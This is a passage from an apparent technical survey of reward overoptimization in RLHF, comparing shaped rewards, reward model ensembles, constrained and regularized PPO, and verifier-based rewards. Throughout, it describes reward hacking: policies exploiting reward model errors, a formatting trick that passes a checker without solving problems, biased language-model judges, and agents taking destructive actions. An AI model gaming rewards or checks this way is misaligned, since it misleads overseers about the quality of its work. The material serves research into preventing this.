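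The bound also limits how far the policy can drift from the reference policy. The reference policy's responses beat one another half the time on average, so its mean shaped reward is 0.5, and no policy can raise that by more than 0.5. The penalized optimum therefore has a KL divergence of at most 0.5/β from the reference policy, or 10 nats at β = 0.05. With normally distributed raw scores, the same β allowed 200 nats. A bounded reward also can't be heavy-tailed, which rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved possible.

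### What shaping did in PPO

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on the UltraFeedback dataset. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's AlpacaEval 2.0 answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the prompts and at the best checkpoint during that pass.

| Reward given to PPO | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
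| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on their own test set, so the final one can do slightly better on AlpacaEval.)

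The policy trained on the raw score ended up writing nonsense. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it began with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

Clipping the reward probably failed because the limits rose with the policy's scores. If the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 1, but once the policy's average reaches 10, the ceiling is about 11. Rescaling by the mean and standard deviation sets no ceiling. Dividing by the running range works better, perhaps because the range grows as scores rise, so each raw point counts for less. This has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β.

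The log-sigmoid curve comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' 2024 paper on transforming rewards. It flattens at the top like the sigmoid but has no lower limit. It had the best peak in the table but didn't hold that level.

Shaping kept the policy good for longer, which makes the stopping time less critical, but it did not produce a better policy than stopping ordinary PPO at the right time. In two-pass training runs by Fu and colleagues, the policy stayed good with Preference As Reward but got worse with min–max rescaling. They still expect reward hacking if training runs long enough.

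One of their measurements suggests why. The reward model's predicted preference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of only 1.4. Above that, the actual win rate fell. But raising the predicted preference from 0.8 to 1 still adds 0.2 to the shaped reward, enough to offset the penalty on 40 nats of KL divergence at β = 0.005.

The theory behind the sigmoid is weaker than the experimental evidence. One theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient, but only among rewards whose average equals the sigmoid, so it doesn't rule out other bounded curves. Another theorem limits the variance of returns to 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite at the γ = 1 used in the experiments.

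Fu and colleagues also think that large rewards do damage by making the critic's predictions harder to learn. As evidence, they report no reward hacking in their experiments with GRPO, which has no critic. The critic can't be the whole explanation, because other experiments with GRPO and its variants did show overoptimization.

GRPO also undoes part of the shaping. Suppose three responses have raw scores of 5, 6 and 7 and the reference response scores 0. Their shaped rewards are 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991, a spread of less than 0.006. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, about as large as they would be without shaping. This may be why Preference As Reward was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO.

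A bounded reward can leave the policy with little incentive to improve on already good responses, even when the reward model is right. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their shaped rewards differ by only 0.009. At β = 0.05, the penalized optimum raises the odds of the better response over the other by a factor of only 1.2, so the policy hardly learns the difference. Comparing against stronger reference responses would move the steep part of the curve toward higher reward-model scores, but it would also reward the policy for going further into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

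### Pessimistic ensembles

Shaping treats every high score alike, whether or not the response deserves it. Scoring each response with an ensemble of reward models is meant to distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones, on the assumption that the models make different mistakes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. The mean is the obvious choice. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

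mean score − λ · (variance of the scores),

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies each rule, with λ = 0.5, to two invented responses.

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5, 1.0, 9.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 |

One reward model badly overrates the second response. That is enough to give it the higher mean, but both pessimistic rules prefer the first.

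Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 44 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels in place of people. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization in PPO and ended with higher gold scores than a single reward model, but their gold scores still declined. A small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented the decline with no notable loss of quality, even with the flipped labels. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent it, and its final gold score was much lower. With the flipped labels, the plain mean did best at β = 0.1, ten times what the pessimistic rules needed.

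For best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic rules eliminated overoptimization in tests with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

### Errors that every reward model shares

These ensembles work only to the extent that their members disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured that disagreement in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models looked interchangeable on held-out comparisons. For summarization at the 3-billion-parameter size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

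The reward models agreed much less on responses that optimization had selected. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reward models that shared the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble like that of Coste and colleagues is less diverse than its size suggests. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were more robust, but they require much more compute.

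Eisenstein and colleagues also had to fix the arbitrary zero point. If each reward model adds its own constant for every prompt, the lowest or median score means nothing. They therefore added a small term to the training loss,

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

Even in the diverse ensembles, the reward models shared faults that PPO exploited. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the policy converges to the optimal policy for the average reward model, which keeps any bias that all the members share.

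The other drawback of an ensemble is the compute needed to train several networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead attaches three scoring layers to one network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this avoided much of the decline seen with a single score. But the three scores come from the same internal features, so they probably share more errors than the scores of separately trained models do.

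Another shortcut, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models into one network. A version that Fu and colleagues built from five reward models reached a win rate of 60.7% after one pass, compared with 0.1% for the raw score, but it deteriorated during the second pass.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Some rewards combine several scores, each of which may stop tracking quality beyond a different value. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call that value the score's proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. One, METEOR, measures overlap with a reference reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measures whether the reply has the same intent as the reference, such as asking or informing. They used a separate average of text-quality and diversity metrics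 as a stand-in for the true reward.

As PPO raised either score alone, the true reward rose and then fell. The best combination of the two scores differed from the scores at those separate peaks, because raising one score also affects the other.

Their best method reverses the usual roles of reward and penalty. It minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. Training continually adjusts each score's weight, raising it when the score is below its proxy point and lowering it when the score is above. The weight can become negative, in which case further increases in the score reduce the total reward.

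With a single reward model, the method in theory only sets β automatically, because the policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given mean score is again an exponential tilt. With several scores, it also sets their relative weights and changes them during training.

The constrained policies outperformed ordinary PPO and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. But when the targets were 10% too low, the policy stopped improving early, at a lower quality, and when they were 10% too high, overoptimization returned. Finding accurate targets took ten preliminary runs and repeated access to the true reward. A variant that searched for them during a single run did well, but Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to good values.

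Keeping the proxy score steady doesn't guarantee steady quality, either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used constrained PPO as a baseline. It held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. This is possible because many different policies can have the same average proxy score.

### Staying inside the reward model's data

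Dai and colleagues try to identify the responses that the reward model can score reliably. They add a second output to the model and train it to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability of zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice the implementation needs a small cutoff.

When the policy writes an unsupported token, the program sets that token's value to the lowest possible return, regardless of the full response's score. PPO then trains the policy to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, so the ranking of supported responses stays the same.

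In the experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, about the same as on its test set. On unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. Ordinary PPO produced more and more unsupported tokens as overoptimization set in.

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for writing in a style that the reference policy rarely uses, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of labeled examples of that style. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxy reward models of three sizes. Their method reached the highest gold score with each proxy, and the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where it had already declined in runs with a KL penalty.

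The method relies on the reward model being accurate on its training data, so it can't correct for bias in the labels. A response could also be unlike any labeled response as a whole, even if every token in it is supported.

### Retraining and reweighting the reward model

One can update the reward model as the policy changes, instead of keeping the policy near the reward model's data. Ziegler and colleagues did this with new human labels and got better summaries, but collecting labels is slow and expensive.

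Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels. After a stretch of PPO, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The exact weight of a comparison is

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π_ref(y⁺|x) · π_ref(y⁻|x)].

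With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that fits best on the current policy's responses, but with limited data a few comparisons can dominate the fit. If the log-probability of each response in a pair has risen by 10 nats, the pair's weight is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces this one to about 1.02.

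They also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that policy. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 73.6% after three rounds of training, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Changing β alone did not match these gains.

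A separate test, with one seed, shows where the improvement came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-round version gained. Ackermann's later study of gradient regularization supports this, since reference resets helped several models there without any retraining of the reward model. Reweighting probably contributes little because the flattened weights are so close to 1. The reward model also can't learn about a kind of response from old comparisons that contain no examples of it.

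### Hedging between close scores

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think that pessimistic methods are often too cautious. They assume that the scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ points. Their method minimizes the worst possible regret rather than maximizing the worst possible reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same errors.

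For the two responses from earlier with scores of 3.0 and 3.1, any δ above 0.1 gives an optimal probability for the better one of

0.5 + 0.05/δ.

That comes to 75% at δ = 0.2 and 55% at δ = 1. Ordinary reward maximization would push it toward 100% no matter how small the lead is. In training, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives.

Wang and colleagues compared it with several other remedies, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy and five random seeds. The gold score is the improvement over the initial policy, as measured by a separate reward model.

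| Method | Peak gold score | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 |
| Behavior-supported regularization | 0.96 | 42 |
| Maximizing the worst possible reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Minimizing the worst possible regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Ensembles and behavior-supported regularization did worse than plain PPO here, contrary to the results of Coste and Dai and their colleagues. This may be partly because the table compares peaks, which don't show the benefit of a remedy that mainly prevents a late decline, such as the shaped rewards of Fu and colleagues. The models and tuning also differed, and each group found its own method best, so none of these rankings is likely to hold everywhere.

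### Rewards from a checker

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can give 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the average reward is then the probability of passing the check, so it cannot exceed 1. The reward also pushes the policy less as the policy improves, because every advantage is zero in a GRPO group where all the answers pass.

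The ideal policy doesn't need to move far from the reference policy, either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the penalized optimum converges to the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the restricted policy's KL divergence from it is log(1/p), which is 2.3 nats for p = 10% and 4.6 nats for p = 1%.

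Without the KL penalty (β = 0), every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that repeats a single memorized solution. Even a very small penalty would make the objective favor the correct policy nearest the starting model.

Several recipes drop the KL penalty anyway. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models are prone to. It leaves out the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without the penalty. Ackermann's later school-math results support leaving it out. When a program checked the answers, the penalty either lowered accuracy or made little difference.

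Checkable tasks now extend beyond mathematics. *K2-Think* (2025), a reasoning system trained with GRPO, used nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers, covering math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

### Exploiting a checker or a judge

A checker's score can't become extreme, but it can still be wrong. If a checker accepts any answer that uses a certain formatting trick, a policy can use the trick every time and score a perfect 1 without solving any problems, the same score as a policy that solves them all.

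The KL penalty helps in some of these cases. Correct answers and the trick both get a reward of 1, so the optimal policy under the penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem 60% of the time and uses the trick 0.1% of the time, correct answers stay 600 times as common as the trick. On a hard problem that it solves only 0.01% of the time, the trick stays ten times as common as a correct answer at any β. Without a penalty, a policy that always uses the trick gets the same reward as one that always answers correctly, even on the easy problem.

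This fits the earlier experiment in which a small language model judged math answers, and the larger policy's accuracy collapsed without a penalty but improved with one. Fu and colleagues cite studies that found other weaknesses in language model judges, such as favoring their own answers or being swayed by the order of the options.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the judge model a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The reward is the average probability of a yes, which lies between 0 and 1. A judge that answered yes to everything would give every response the same reward and the policy would learn nothing, so the judge is trained with a penalty on its rate of yes answers.

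Even an accurate check of the final result doesn't test how the policy reached it. Fu and colleagues also cite a report of models reaching correct mathematical answers through unsound reasoning. *RLVP* (2026) studies agents that issue computer commands and adds a penalty whenever a program detects a forbidden action. Over five seeds, the penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth of the number under outcome-only training, and the agents issued more productive commands. The paper recommends penalizing only concrete actions that a program can verify, and pairing each penalty with credit for the compliant alternative so that the agent doesn't stop acting.

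### Where to intervene

Eisenstein and colleagues argue for working on the reward because a KL penalty corrects none of the reward model's errors, and a policy should move away from its starting point when the improvement is real. Dai and colleagues argue that distance from the reference policy poorly predicts where the reward model is reliable. Wang and colleagues object that methods that keep the policy near its starting point "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized".

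Work on corrected rewards gives some reason to keep the KL penalty. PPO exploited even the diverse reward model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, who see reward correction and the KL penalty as complementary. Fu and colleagues used a small KL penalty alongside their bounded reward, and Ackermann and colleagues moved the penalty's reference policy but kept the penalty. Wang and colleagues train without a penalty, but they increase δ as the KL divergence from the initial policy grows, so drift still affects training. They also rely on a stronger reward model to tune the method.

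Coste and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for combining pessimistic ensembles with a KL penalty. The ensembles alone left some overoptimization, and a KL penalty strong enough to prevent it alone greatly reduced quality, but the ensembles with a twentieth of that penalty avoided both problems. However, they flipped labels at random, whereas human labelers can share a preference, such as a taste for longer answers, which every member of an ensemble will then learn. A KL penalty still limits the damage in that case, because it doesn't depend on the reward models disagreeing.
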